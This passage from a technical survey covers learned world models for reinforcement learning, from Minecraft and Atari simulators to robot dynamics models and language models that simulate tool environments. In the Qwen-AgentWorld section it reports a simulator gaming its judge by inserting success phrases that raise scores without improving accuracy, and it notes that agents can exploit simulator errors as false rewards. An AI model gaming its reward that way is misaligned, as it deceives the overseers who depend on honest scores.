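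Hafner and colleagues also let a person play inside Dreamer 4's simulator. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, compared with five in the large version of Oasis, an earlier Minecraft simulator. When the player placed a few blocks in Oasis, it soon added large structures that nobody had built. In this respect, Oasis resembles the simulators that continue an expert's usual behaviour regardless of the action. Dreamer 4's better handling of a person's new actions is more direct evidence of generalisation than its diamond score.

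The simulator needed few recorded actions to learn what the controls do. Hafner and colleagues trained another version on all the video but with actions for only 100 hours of it. This version achieved 85% of the improvement that a full set of actions brings on one measure of image accuracy, and all of it on another. When they supplied actions only for Minecraft's ordinary world, the simulator achieved 76% and 80% of the improvement in the game's two other dimensions. However, its training included video of those dimensions. An earlier version trained without video of one of them, the Nether, predicted it poorly.

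Dreamer 4 succeeded with a frozen simulator, while other new policies failed in theirs. It had three advantages: its policy starts from imitation instead of random behaviour, the penalty keeps the policy close to the recorded play, and the recordings come from many hours of varied human activity. The published comparisons don't separate the effects of these advantages.

### Are the problems "fundamentally different"?

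Zhao and colleagues are right about the learning problem, but their claim is too strong if they mean the simulator, because the tokens, network, loss and reward predictor can all stay the same. Chen, Shi and colleagues used DreamerV3 for both settings and moved their passive agent part of the way back to online learning just by adding data. An online Transformer agent such as STORM would need safeguards to work offline, but these could be added to the policy's training without changing the simulator.

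Online and offline training differ in the data and in what the agent can do about its mistakes. Chen, Chen and colleagues note that the policies a simulator has to evaluate usually differ much more from those that produced its training data offline than online. They add that an inaccurate simulator can sometimes help an online agent by encouraging exploration.

Offline agents must rely instead on uncertainty estimates, which can be poor. In WHALE's tests on five robot-arm tasks, disagreement among three separately trained Transformers had an average correlation of only 0.10 with the actual error in the predicted images. Zhang and colleagues raised the correlation to 0.55 by having one simulator predict the same moment from different earlier frames and comparing the predictions, much as ADM-v2 does.

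As in the two-environment example for RT's theorem, no estimation method lets an offline learner distinguish environments that produce the same records, but an online learner can try the missing action. How much this matters in practice depends on how much of the environment the data cover. It may hardly matter if the recordings are varied, and an online agent that never reaches the second level of Frostbite learns no more about that level than an offline agent whose recordings lack it.

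## Model size, many environments and transfer to new ones

With a fixed dataset, researchers can still change the simulator's size or add recordings from other environments. Kim tried both on Atari games. Other teams have tested whether a simulator trained on many environments also works in one it wasn't trained on.

### Seven depths on 26 games

For each game, Kim first trained an expert policy in the real game for up to about 100 million steps, or 400 million frames. The expert then recorded 100,000 transitions. At step $i$ of the recording, a random action replaced the expert's with probability

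$$p_i=1-\frac{\log_{10}(1+i)}{5}.$$

This is 40% after 1,000 steps, 20% after 10,000 and almost zero at the end, with an average of about 9%. Purely random play would never reach the later stages of games such as Hero. A simulator trained only on expert play tends to break down when a policy deviates from what the expert did.

The simulators had 2, 4, 8, 12, 24, 48 or 96 layers and represented each token as 512 numbers, so they ranged from about 6 million to 300 million parameters. Kim compared their errors on held-out recordings, averaged over eight training runs.

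| Error as depth increases | Number of games | Games |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models do worse | 6 | Alien, Amidar, Breakout, Gopher, Kangaroo, Ms. Pac-Man |
| Worse, then better | 2 | Pong, Qbert |
| Better throughout | 12 | Assault, Asterix, Boxing, Chopper Command, Crazy Climber, Demon Attack, Hero, James Bond, Krull, Private Eye, Road Runner, Up N Down |
| About the same | 6 | Bank Heist, Battle Zone, Freeway, Frostbite, Kung Fu Master, Seaquest |

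In Amidar, models with 8 to 12 layers had the lowest error. In Pong, the error fell up to 8 layers, rose between 12 and 48, and was lowest at 96. Tests that stopped at 48 layers would have suggested that a small simulator works best for Pong.

### Double descent

Classical statistics predicts that test error falls as a model grows, then rises as the model starts to fit noise. Pong's curve falls a second time, a pattern called *double descent*. The peak between the two falls is typically near the *interpolation threshold*, the smallest size at which a model can fit every training example exactly.

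Linear regression shows why. Suppose there are $n$ noisy examples and $p$ weights to learn, and the inputs are independent and normally distributed. If $p>n$, many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, and we take the one with the smallest sum of squares. With noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the noise adds the following to the expected test error:

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{p}{n-p-1}\quad(p<n-1),\qquad\qquad \sigma^2\,\frac{n}{p-n-1}\quad(p>n+1).$$

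With 100 examples, this is about $1\sigma^2$ for 50 weights, $10\sigma^2$ for 90, $11\sigma^2$ for 110, $1\sigma^2$ for 200 and $0.1\sigma^2$ for 1,000. Near 100 weights, there is hardly any choice of weights, so the fit has to bend sharply to reach every noisy point. With many more weights than examples, a smoother fit is possible. Transformers have no such exact formula, but large networks often show the same pattern.

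Kim explains all four groups of games by the position of this threshold, and argues that in Amidar even the largest model hasn't passed it. But every Amidar model with four or more layers had a training loss of practically zero, which normally means a model has passed the threshold. So larger simulators do overfit on Amidar, but double descent doesn't explain why a 96-layer model recovers on Pong but not on Amidar.

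Kim attributes the flat curves to simple dynamics, such as cars moving at constant speed in Freeway. But a curve also flattens if the remaining error comes from chance events, such as which opponents enter in Kung Fu Master, because no model can predict those. The experiment varied only the depth of single-game models and used one learning rate and no dropout, so different training settings might move some games to another group.

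### One simulator for every game

Kim then trained models each on the recordings from all 26 games combined, 2.6 million transitions in total. The three largest had 4, 8 and 24 layers and tokens 2,048 numbers wide, or roughly 200 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Among these three, error never rose with model size in any game, including Amidar and Pong.

However, when Kim compared shared and single-game models of the same size (24 layers, width 512) on four games, the single-game model was more accurate on all four. The shared model has to divide its capacity among 26 games, and what it learns about one game can interfere with another, which researchers call *negative transfer*.

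The shared models had 26 times as much data as the single-game ones, which alone could reduce overfitting. To separate variety from quantity, Kim kept the total at 100,000 transitions and replaced half of the Amidar data with Assault data. The error on Amidar jumped between 12 and 24 layers with Amidar data alone, but with the mixture it kept falling up to 48 layers and rose only at 96. Mixing in Gopher, another game where large models overfit, delayed the rise much less. This suggests variety itself helps, although Kim tested only two pairs of games and calls the result preliminary.

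*Mixture-of-World Models* reduces interference by giving different games partly separate networks. A learned vector for each game selects a few "expert" Transformers, whose outputs go to a Transformer that all games share. Games whose training gradients point in similar directions also share an image encoder. One agent trained online on all 26 games reached a mean of 110.4% of human level on Atari 100k. Separate STORM agents for each game averaged 114.2% and used twice as many parameters in total. The gap is small compared with the differences between published STORM scores, so using half as many parameters seems to reduce performance little. The score does not measure transfer to new games, since the agent trained on all the games in the test.

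### Policies trained in the Atari simulators

To test whether the simulators were good enough to learn in, Kim trained a policy from scratch inside the best single-game simulator for each game. Each policy used the same network, learning algorithm and number of training steps as the expert. In the real games, the policies scored a median of 0.770 and a mean of 0.749, on a scale where random play is 0 and the expert is 1. They beat the expert in Amidar, Gopher and Seaquest.

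New policies did far worse in the frozen simulators that Lu and colleagues took from online agents. The scales differ, but differences in the data probably explain much of the gap. The expert recordings cover late stages of each game and include deliberate mistakes, while an online agent spends much of its 100,000 steps playing badly. Kim also used separate reward classifiers chosen to avoid false rewards.

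The median of 0.770 therefore doesn't measure online sample efficiency. An agent on Atari 100k has to learn to play well within 100,000 steps, whereas these recordings came from experts that had trained for up to 1,000 times as long. The median also doesn't show how much the simulator contributed, because Kim doesn't report how well a policy would do if it only imitated the recordings.

The comparison of sizes is better evidence that simulator accuracy matters. In four games, Kim trained policies in simulators of two sizes, with 16 runs for each. In Amidar and Qbert, the 12-layer simulators had lower error than larger ones and produced better policies. In Demon Attack, the 48-layer simulator had lower error than the 24-layer one and produced better policies. In Kung Fu Master, size hardly affected the error, and the policies were about equally good. Error on held-out recordings was a useful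 guide to policy quality in these games, perhaps because the recordings included random actions, which raised the error of simulators that had learned only the expert's habits.

The reward classifiers' F1 correlated with the policies' scores at 0.414, which suggests that reward prediction matters too. But with only 26 games, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 0.7, and a difficult game might lower both numbers without one causing the other. Kim trained no policies in the shared 26-game simulator, so we don't know whether its steadier scaling leads to better play.

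### Dynamics transferred better than behaviour

A simulator is used *zero-shot* if it gets no training on the new environment, and *few-shot* if it first trains on a small amount of data from it. In *A Generalist Dynamics Model for Control* (2023), Schubert, Zhang and colleagues at DeepMind tested both with simulated robots. Their Transformer represents each number as one token, as the Trajectory Transformer does. To choose an action, a planner samples many random action sequences, predicts the outcome of each with the Transformer, and carries out the first action of the best sequence.

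For the zero-shot test, a program generated robots with chain-like limbs and between 4 and 20 joint movements. The Transformer trained on expert recordings from up to 10,000 of these robots, and the planner then had to make ten new ones walk forward. The new robots had different body plans but came from the same generator. With the largest model (362 million parameters), the planner averaged about half of the best possible return.

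The same network can also act as an imitation policy by predicting the expert's next action. As a policy, it did not generalise significantly to the new robots, even though Schubert and colleagues started each episode with optimal behaviour for it to continue. A policy trained on a single robot reached about 80% of the best score, so neither the data nor the network's size explains the failure.

Schubert and colleagues suggest that the physics varies less between robots than the best way to move does. One robot should walk like a centipede and another should roll, but both obey the same laws of motion. They add that planning with random actions may keep an imperfect model from getting stuck. The planner also compares many possible futures before each step, which is an advantage that has little to do with transfer and could take tens of seconds per step in extreme cases. The result supports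 combining a transferred dynamics model with a planner, but doesn't isolate the dynamics model's contribution.

In the few-shot test, the Transformer was pretrained on 80 environments that did not resemble the target, a cart that has to swing up and balance a pole. It failed on the cart without further training. After fine-tuning, it matched a Transformer trained from scratch on 100 to 1,000 times as much data from the cart. With only ten episodes, however, a small feedforward network trained from scratch outperformed both. Adding carts with two and three poles to the pretraining improved the results. Pretraining did not significantly help when the target was a two-legged walker. Schubert and colleagues think 80 environments cover the range of possible robots too thinly for such a complex target.

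### TrajWorld and its close relatives

Yin and colleagues tested transfer again in 2025 with TrajWorld, which they trained on 1.3 million trajectories from 80 environments. They held out the standard Gym versions of HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D. These environments were new only in a narrow sense, because the training data included another software suite's versions of all three robots, with different state definitions and physical constants, and many variants with different numbers of limbs.

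Yin and colleagues removed two of the six data sources to check that the benefit didn't depend on such relatives, and found that training on the rest still helped. But the remaining sources also contained a walker, a hopper and many of the modified bodies, so the test doesn't show whether TrajWorld would still benefit without close relatives in its training data.

The zero-shot tests were modest. Those with altered gravity and friction, which also showed the value of history, kept the same robot. In another, TrajWorld was given ten steps from a cart with two or three poles and predicted the next ten. Its training data included carts with one pole. The predicted cart moved in roughly the right way when pushed left or right, but Yin and colleagues show only example plots of the cart's position, not of the poles, whose motion is harder to predict.

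Yin and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained TrajWorld on each of 15 D4RL datasets for the held-out robots. On 12 of the datasets, it had a lower average prediction error than a version trained from scratch. The advantage grew as they reduced the fine-tuning data. The same pretraining made an ensemble of feedforward networks worse.

They then used the fine-tuned simulators to estimate the returns of existing policies. The table gives the average absolute error of these estimates, first for TrajWorld trained from scratch and then for the pretrained version.

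| Dataset | Hopper | Walker2D | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 259 → 98 | 312 → 269 | 1,028 → 1,059 |
| Medium-replay | 60 → 73 | 54 → 182 | 540 → 540 |
| Medium | 81 → 127 | 61 → 101 | 568 → 444 |
| Medium-expert | 48 → 69 | 60 → 72 | 809 → 528 |
| Expert | 105 → 42 | 272 → 100 | 1,013 → 841 |

Pretraining lowered the error on seven datasets, raised it on seven and left one unchanged. On Hopper and Walker2D, it helped when the data came only from a random or an expert policy and hurt on the three datasets in between, possibly because recordings from half-trained policies already resemble much of what the tested policies do. Pretraining on other robots would then add little and could interfere. The average rank correlation over all 15 datasets rose only from 0.82 to 0.85.

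### WestWorld: 89 environments

*WestWorld* (Wang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) adds nine sets of recordings from real robot arms to the TrajWorld data, for a total of 89 environments. Its simulator combines attention with a recurrent-style layer. Like *Mixture-of-World Models*, it mixes the outputs of several expert networks according to the system it is simulating. It also receives a description of the robot's body as a tree of parts that starts at the torso, and it adds a learned vector for each part's position in the tree to that part's tokens. It predicts up to 100 steps in one pass instead of feeding its predictions back step by step.

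The table gives the average absolute error over 100 predicted steps (50 for Cassie), as a percentage of each variable's range. All models received 50 steps of history. Wang and colleagues retrained TrajWorld on the same 89 environments for the comparison.

| New robot | Closest robots in the training data | Training on the new robot | WestWorld | TrajWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | Other versions of the walker | None | 16.4 | 22.3 |
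| Hopper | Other versions of the hopper | None | 13.7 | 17.4 |
| Franka arm on a mobile base | Franka arms, in six datasets | None | 7.7 | 13.1 |
| Cassie, a real two-legged robot | Simulated walkers | 10 episodes | 5.3 | 7.8 |
| Unitree A1, a real four-legged robot | A simulated four-legged robot | 10 episodes | 4.2 | 5.1 |
| UR5, a real arm | Other real arms | 10 episodes | 4.9 | 8.1 |

WestWorld was the most accurate in every row, but its zero-shot errors were large. If a variable's values were spread evenly over its range, always guessing the middle would give an error of 25%. In physical units, WestWorld's root mean squared error was about 1.6 metres per second for Walker2D's forward speed and 0.2 radians for Hopper's leg angle. The Hopper error is as large as the torso tilt that ends an episode.

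Fine-tuning WestWorld on ten episodes from the new robot clearly lowered its errors. It also gave much lower errors than training from scratch on the same episodes. The body description helped mainly on the walking robots. Without it, the zero-shot error on Walker2D rose from 16.4% to 21.2%, while the error on the Franka arm hardly changed.

Wang and colleagues also trained both simulators on between 1 and 89 environments. TrajWorld's error rose clearly as they added environments, while WestWorld's stayed roughly level. The test data changed along with the training data, so TrajWorld's error may have risen partly because the added environments were harder. But the tests were the same for both simulators, so the difference between them still supports using partly separate networks.

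### JOWA: new Atari games from 5,000 transitions

In *Scaling Offline Model-Based RL via Jointly-Optimized World-Action Model Pretraining*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2024) tested transfer between games. In their agent, JOWA, one Transformer predicts the next frame, the reward and the end of the episode, and estimates the value of each action. They trained it offline on 15 Atari games, with 10 million transitions from each. To choose an action, JOWA simulates two steps ahead and adds the estimated value of the state it would reach.

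With lookahead, the largest version (150 million parameters) reached 78.9% of human level, averaged over the middle half of the training games, and the smallest (40 million) reached 37.1%. Without lookahead, the largest reached 50.8%. As in Kim's experiments, larger models did not score higher in every game. In Centipede, the score fell from 5,669 for the smallest version to 4,677 for the largest.

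Cheng and colleagues then fine-tuned JOWA on five other Atari games, using 5,000 expert-level transitions (about four episodes) from each. The next table compares it with their versions of other methods. Scores are scaled so that random play is 0 and DQN, an older Atari agent, is 1.

| Method | Score on the new games |
|---|---|
| JOWA, pretrained | 0.647 |
| JOWA, trained only on the 5,000 transitions | 0.181 |
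| FICC, pretrained on predicting frames | 0.575 |
| Multi-Game Decision Transformer, pretrained on predicting actions | 0.377 |
| Imitation, pretrained | 0.205 |

The two methods that learned dynamics did better than the two that learned mainly to predict actions, which is consistent with the DeepMind result. But JOWA also reuses its learned action values in the new games, and Cheng and colleagues don't report how accurately it predicts frames there, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the simulator. The score without pretraining is also a weak baseline, because a network of 150 million parameters is very large for 5,000 transitions.

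JOWA's simulator worked badly as a source of training data. In a test of the smallest version on six training games, replacing half of the real data with simulated steps lowered the mean score from 118% to 45% of human level. Cheng and colleagues suspect that prediction errors accumulated and that COMBO's loss, which they also switched to for this test, penalized unfamiliar actions too strongly. The simulator was useful for looking two steps ahead, but there is no sign that a policy could learn a new game inside it.

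### From prediction to control

The WestWorld experiments come closest to connecting prediction error on a new robot with control of that robot. Wang and colleagues measured zero-shot errors on Walker2D and Hopper, then fine-tuned each pretrained simulator on data from the robot and used the simulator for planning. Schubert's team introduced the TDM design in 2023.

| Simulator | Walker2D, zero-shot error | Walker2D, reward | Hopper, zero-shot error | Hopper, reward |
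|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward ensemble | 26.0% | 191 | 20.0% | 201 |
| TDM | 20.1% | 208 | 17.6% | 155 |
| TrajWorld | 22.3% | 1,934 | 17.4% | 534 |
| WestWorld | 16.4% | 2,135 | 13.7% | 2,254 |

The most accurate simulator gave the highest reward on both robots, but otherwise prediction error was a poor indicator of reward. On Walker2D, TDM predicted better than TrajWorld before fine-tuning but gave about a ninth of the reward. On Hopper, their errors were almost equal, but TrajWorld gave more than three times as much reward.

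The rewards also don't measure control of an unfamiliar robot, because the simulators had already been fine-tuned on plenty of data from the test robots. To collect that data, Wang and colleagues ran a planner for 100 episodes of 1,000 steps. At each step the planner tried 256 action sequences, each 100 steps long, and they kept the best tenth, which adds up to about 256 million steps. During the tests, the planner's objective also rewarded staying close to a recorded expert trajectory. Pretraining still helped. With the same fine-tuning data but no pretraining, WestWorld earned 708 on Walker2D and 555 on Hopper.

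Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller version of WestWorld on a real Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, after fine-tuning the model on simulated data for that robot. The robot walked straight to its target. With a TrajWorld model prepared the same way, it couldn't reliably stand up and walk. This is a demanding test of control, but the model had again trained on a simulated version of the robot.

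Low prediction error on a new environment has therefore not been shown to lead to good policies there. The best evidence for control without any data from the new environment is still the 2023 DeepMind experiment by Schubert and colleagues, in which planning achieved about half of the best return on robots from a familiar family. They reported prediction errors only for models trained on a single environment, so we can't tell how accurate the simulator was on the ten new robots. Measuring its errors for each robot on the action sequences the planner tried would show whether planning worked best where the predictions were most accurate.

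## Language models as simulators of text and tool environments

Many AI agents exchange text with a computer system. An airline's booking agent, for example, sends a flight search and gets back a list of flights. A pretrained language model can simulate the system by generating the reply, even if it has never trained on that system's records.

### An environment described in a prompt

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OccuBench*, write such a simulator as

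$$(s_{t+1},o_{t+1})=f_\theta(s_t,a_t;c).$$

The action $a_t$ is a tool call, consisting of a function name and its arguments, and the observation $o_{t+1}$ is the text the agent gets back. The configuration $c$ contains the rules of the environment, a description of each tool, the starting state, and notes on the state variables (for example, that the remaining inventory falls after each booking). At each turn, the language model reads $c$ and the interaction so far, then generates $o_{t+1}$.

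The program doesn't store the state $s_t$ that appears in the formula, so the model has to infer it from the transcript, for example that two of a hotel's five rooms are now taken. OTTO's simulator, by contrast, outputs every number of the next state and takes it as input at the next step. Text environments also hide more than Hopper does, because the true state contains more than the text describes, as *From Word to World* (2025) notes. The state can even be too large for one prompt, and a fixed prompt may then omit information the simulator needs, according to *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026).

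OTTO learns Hopper's dynamics from recordings of Hopper. A language model learns during pretraining how booking systems usually work, so it can simulate one without any recordings, but any cancellation rules it produces for a particular airline are guesses unless the prompt includes them. It also doesn't need a learned step embedding, because it can count the turns if the transcript starts at the beginning of the episode.

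### Simia-RL: training an agent against o4-mini

Li, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, used OpenAI's o4-mini as a simulator for training smaller language models. Their method, Simia-RL, follows a first round of fine-tuning:

1. Fine-tune the agent on simulated conversations. For customer service, GPT-5 and o4-mini expanded about 5,000 example conversations into 90,000, making up the tool outputs as well.
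2. Let the agent attempt a task. After each message, o4-mini receives the rules, the transcript and a reference conversation. If the agent has called a tool correctly, o4-mini takes the result from the reference conversation or, if it isn't there, generates a plausible one. It also writes the customer's messages.
3. When the attempt ends, have o4-mini read the transcript and give a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure.
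4. Repeat the task to get 16 attempts, and make the agent more likely to act as it did in the better ones.

The last step uses the GRPO algorithm, which scores attempt $i$ by its *advantage*, $A_i=(r_i-\bar r)/\sigma_r$, where $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task.

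The table gives average scores on τ²-Bench, where agents serve airline and retail customers. The tools are working programs, and GPT-4.1 simulates the customers.

| Agent | Before training | After fine-tuning | After Simia-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.7 | 40.1 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 23.8 | 49.3 | 51.0 |

Fine-tuning on simulated conversations produced most of the improvement, and reinforcement learning in the simulator added only two or three points. Li and colleagues don't compare this with training in the real τ²-Bench environment, because that also requires simulated customers. They make that comparison with Qwen2.5-7B on OfficeBench, whose tasks involve several office applications.

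| Training | Two applications | Three applications |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 57.8 | 27.3 |
| Then reinforcement learning in the real environment | 60.8 | 28.6 |
| Then reinforcement learning in the simulator | 64.7 | 34.5 |

Li and colleagues attribute the simulator's advantage to more helpful feedback. In one case, the real program returned only a fixed error message, while o4-mini explained that a meeting overlapped with a lunch break. Training may therefore benefit from feedback that the real environment would never give. The scores appear to come from only about 50 tasks of each kind, so the simulator's lead is two or three tasks. The published simulator prompt for OfficeBench has a field for each task's "testbed data", so the result doesn't show that o4-mini would do as well if it had to make up the data.

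### The right reply with the wrong state

In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) measured how accurately seven language models simulate tools. They gave each model the complete current state, the tool call and the tool's source code, so it didn't have to reconstruct the state from a transcript. The model had to output the tool's reply and a list of changes to the state. A program then applied these changes and compared the result with what the real code had produced. A reply counted as correct only if it matched exactly, and a state counted as correct only if every value was right.

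The 400 test cases come from 167 environments. The table shows the range of state accuracy across the seven models and separate results for GLM-5, which gave the most accurate replies.

| Real changes to the state | Correct state, all models | Correct state, GLM-5 | Correct reply, GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99–100% | 100% | 77% |
| 1 | 36–72% | 64% | 96% |
| 2 | 8–28% | 24% | 92% |
| 3 | 24–36% | 28% | 90% |
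| 4 | 6–30% | 22% | 86% |
| 5 | 0–4% | 2% | 90% |
| 6 | 0–8% | 4% | 60% |
| 7–12 | 4–28% | 28% | 70% |

The partial recovery in the last row comes from repetitive updates, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar.

Some of the decline follows from the strict scoring. If GLM-5 had an independent 64% chance of getting each change right, it would get all five right only 11% of the time. Some values are also impossible to predict, such as the exact time the code runs. Between 23% and 28% of the wrong states with three or more changes involved such a value.

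But the models also made obvious mistakes. One reply described a task as already complete, although the prompt listed it as in progress. Letting the models reason before answering helped little. For five of them, accuracy on state-changing actions went from 10–23% to 19–25%. Newer models may do better.

The agent sees only the reply, so it cannot detect many of these errors. With five changes, four of the models still gave exactly the right reply for 73% to 90% of their wrong states.

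### How one missed update corrupts the reward

Suppose a customer wants two seats on the same flight, for Ana and Ben. Flight 10 has one seat left and flight 12 has five. The agent mistakenly starts booking on flight 10, and the simulator confirms Ana's seat but fails to update the number of seats left.

| Step | Real system | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Book Ana on flight 10 | Confirmed | Confirmed |
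| Check flight 10 | 0 seats left | 1 seat left |
| Book Ben on flight 10 | Error: sold out | Confirmed |
| Reward if the agent stops here | 0 | 1 |

The simulator's mistake has corrupted two later observations. It has also corrupted the reward, because a language model judges success from the transcript, which contains two confirmations and no sign of a problem.

Suppose that 8 of 16 attempts go this way, while the other 8 check the seats first and choose flight 12. With the real rewards, the careful attempts have an advantage of +1 and the careless ones −1, so the agent learns to check. In the simulator, all 16 attempts earn a reward of 1 and every advantage is zero, so the agent gets no signal to check. The agent can also learn to exploit such errors, as with any false reward.

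Storing the state separately makes such errors less likely. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with Trace2Env, a method for simulating systems that are no longer available but have left logs of past interactions. A language model turns the logs into a reference collection of rules and examples. During simulation, a model consults this collection and proposes a reply and a list of state changes, and a program checks the changes before saving them. For instance, deleting a file often produces no output, but the saved state records the deletion, so the simulator can return an error if the agent tries to open the file many turns later.

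Long and colleagues tested Trace2Env over many turns in two text games. When they replayed the agents' actions in the real games, more actions were valid with Trace2Env than with an ordinary prompted simulator. Trace2Env's program can reject a change that breaks a known rule, but it may not detect that a rule is missing.

### Simulated environments as tests

OccuBench uses language-model simulators to evaluate agents rather than train them. Its 382 tasks cover 100 kinds of professional work, such as emergency triage and customs processing, most of which have no public test environment. Gemini 3 Flash simulates the tools, and an automated verifier checks each transcript against a list of criteria.

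Hu and colleagues ran eight agents on the same tasks with three different simulators. The agents completed an average of 67.9% of tasks when Gemini 3 Flash was the simulator, 63.4% with Qwen 3.5 Plus and 29.3% with GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 was the best agent with all three simulators but the worst simulator. When simulating a triage task, it added two empty rooms that weren't in the specification. The agent put a patient in one of them and failed, because the criteria required the room that another patient had just left.

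The 29.3% may make GPT-5.2 look worse than it is, because Hu and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to check that the tasks were solvable. They also count GPT-5.2's refusal to accept a late product return as an error, though the refusal was arguably realistic because the order record listed a 30-day return window. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3.5 Plus put 24 of the 28 pairs of agents in the same order, which suggests that simulated tests are better for comparing agents than for measuring their absolute ability.

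Simulated tests can also include failures that would be hard to arrange in a real system. When Hu and colleagues told the simulator to leave out some data without warning, the average for nine agents fell from 67.5% to 53.4%.

### Training a language model to simulate

Fine-tuning on logged interactions makes language models more like the simulators in the earlier sections. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes some models that predict the whole next observation and others that predict only what changed, which avoids regenerating an entire web page after each click. *Imagine-then-Plan* (2026) describes training on both expert episodes and roll-outs.

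The largest effort among these is *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026), which used more than 10 million trajectories from seven kinds of environment, including command-line terminals, web search and phone apps. GPT-5.2 scored the resulting simulators from 0 to 100 by comparing their predictions with real observations on tasks from sources outside the training data. Training raised the smaller model's score from 47.7 to 56.4 and the larger one's from 54.7 to 58.7. GPT-5.4, with no special training as a simulator, scored 58.3.

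In a separate test of transfer, the Qwen Team trained a model with reinforcement learning on terminal data alone. Its score rose by 14.2 points on terminals, 11.5 on software engineering, 11.8 on search and 5.0 on another set of tools. The team concludes that the model learned general knowledge about how environments respond. But the gains appeared within the first ten training steps, and the training reward came mostly from a language model judge using the same five criteria as the test. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning what the judge scores highly.

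During training, the team saw a simulator exploit its judge by adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to its predictions. These phrases raised its score without making the predictions more accurate. Among other remedies, the team based a tenth of the reward on checks by ordinary code.

Liu and colleagues trained a much smaller simulator, with 4 billion parameters, on 6,230 recorded tool calls. On EnvSimBench, whose environments they had excluded from training, it predicted the correct state in 45.3% of cases, compared with 42.3% for the best of the seven large models, a difference of only 12 cases. The small model was right 80% of the time when one value changed and 2% of the time when five did, so training didn't solve the main problem.

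Agents can also benefit from practising in simulations of environments that the simulator was not trained on. The Qwen Team used its larger simulator to generate 4,000 environments modelled on OpenClaw, an agent platform absent from the simulator's training data. Practising in them raised an agent's scores on two benchmarks from 65.4 to 69.7 and from 47.9 to 55.0. With Qwen3.6-Plus, a general model, as the simulator, the scores were 66.7 and 47.8, so the simulator's specialised training mattered here.

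In another experiment, an agent that practised with simulated web search scored 50.3%, compared with 45.6% for one that practised with a real search engine. The simulators predicted search less accurately than any other domain, with a best score of 37.8 out of 100. Accuracy about the real web mattered less here because the simulator presented a consistent fictional world, so the agent had to search instead of answering from memory. The simulator could also return deliberately incomplete results, so the comparison doesn't show that it was a better copy of the search engine.

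### GenEnv: a simulator that adjusts the difficulty

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, train the simulator and the agent together. The simulator generates tasks along with a way to check the answers, the agent attempts them, and the simulator receives the reward

$$R=\exp\!\big(-\beta(\hat p-0.5)^2\big),$$

where $\hat p$ is the agent's success rate on a batch of tasks and $\beta$ sets how quickly the reward falls away from 50%. They show that, under simplifying assumptions, the strength of the agent's learning signal is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is its true chance of success. This is largest at $p=0.5$ and zero when the agent always succeeds or always fails.

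GenEnv raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter agent on five benchmarks from 33.0 to 53.6. The gain was 40.3 points on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks that the researchers split into single steps, but only 2.3 on TravelPlanner. On validation data, GenEnv did 12.3% better than a version whose simulator generated new tasks without learning to adjust them.

However, the simulator can get the highest possible reward even when half of the generated answers in a batch are wrong, because a perfect agent would then succeed half of the time. Checking that outputs have the right format and run without errors wouldn't catch the wrong answers. Guo and colleagues point out that their simulator generates tasks and doesn't predict state transitions. Their results therefore support adjusting the difficulty of practice, but aren't evidence that a language model can keep track of an environment's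 state.

### Online agents without a real environment

Simia-RL is online in that the agent collects new interactions with its latest policy, but no data from the real environment corrects the simulator, so in that sense it is offline. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, count neural networks among the environments an agent can explore. By their standard, Simia-RL is online, though its initial fine-tuning is offline.

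Qwen-AgentWorld also combines offline and online learning, since it trains a simulator on fixed logs and then has an agent practise inside it. Trace2Env relies on fixed logs too, but trains neither the simulator nor the agent. GenEnv keeps changing its simulator in response to the agent's results, but those results come from simulated tasks. Long and colleagues' WorldEvolver is closer to online learning in the usual sense because it stores real outcomes and derives new rules from its wrong predictions. OccuBench involves no training, so the distinction between offline and online learning doesn't apply.

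Pretraining also makes it harder to tell what is missing from an offline simulator's data. A language model trained on many refund policies may predict the replies of a particular airline's refund tool well without having any records of that tool. However, if the airline's rules are unusual, the model still needs the rules or a record of a real refund.
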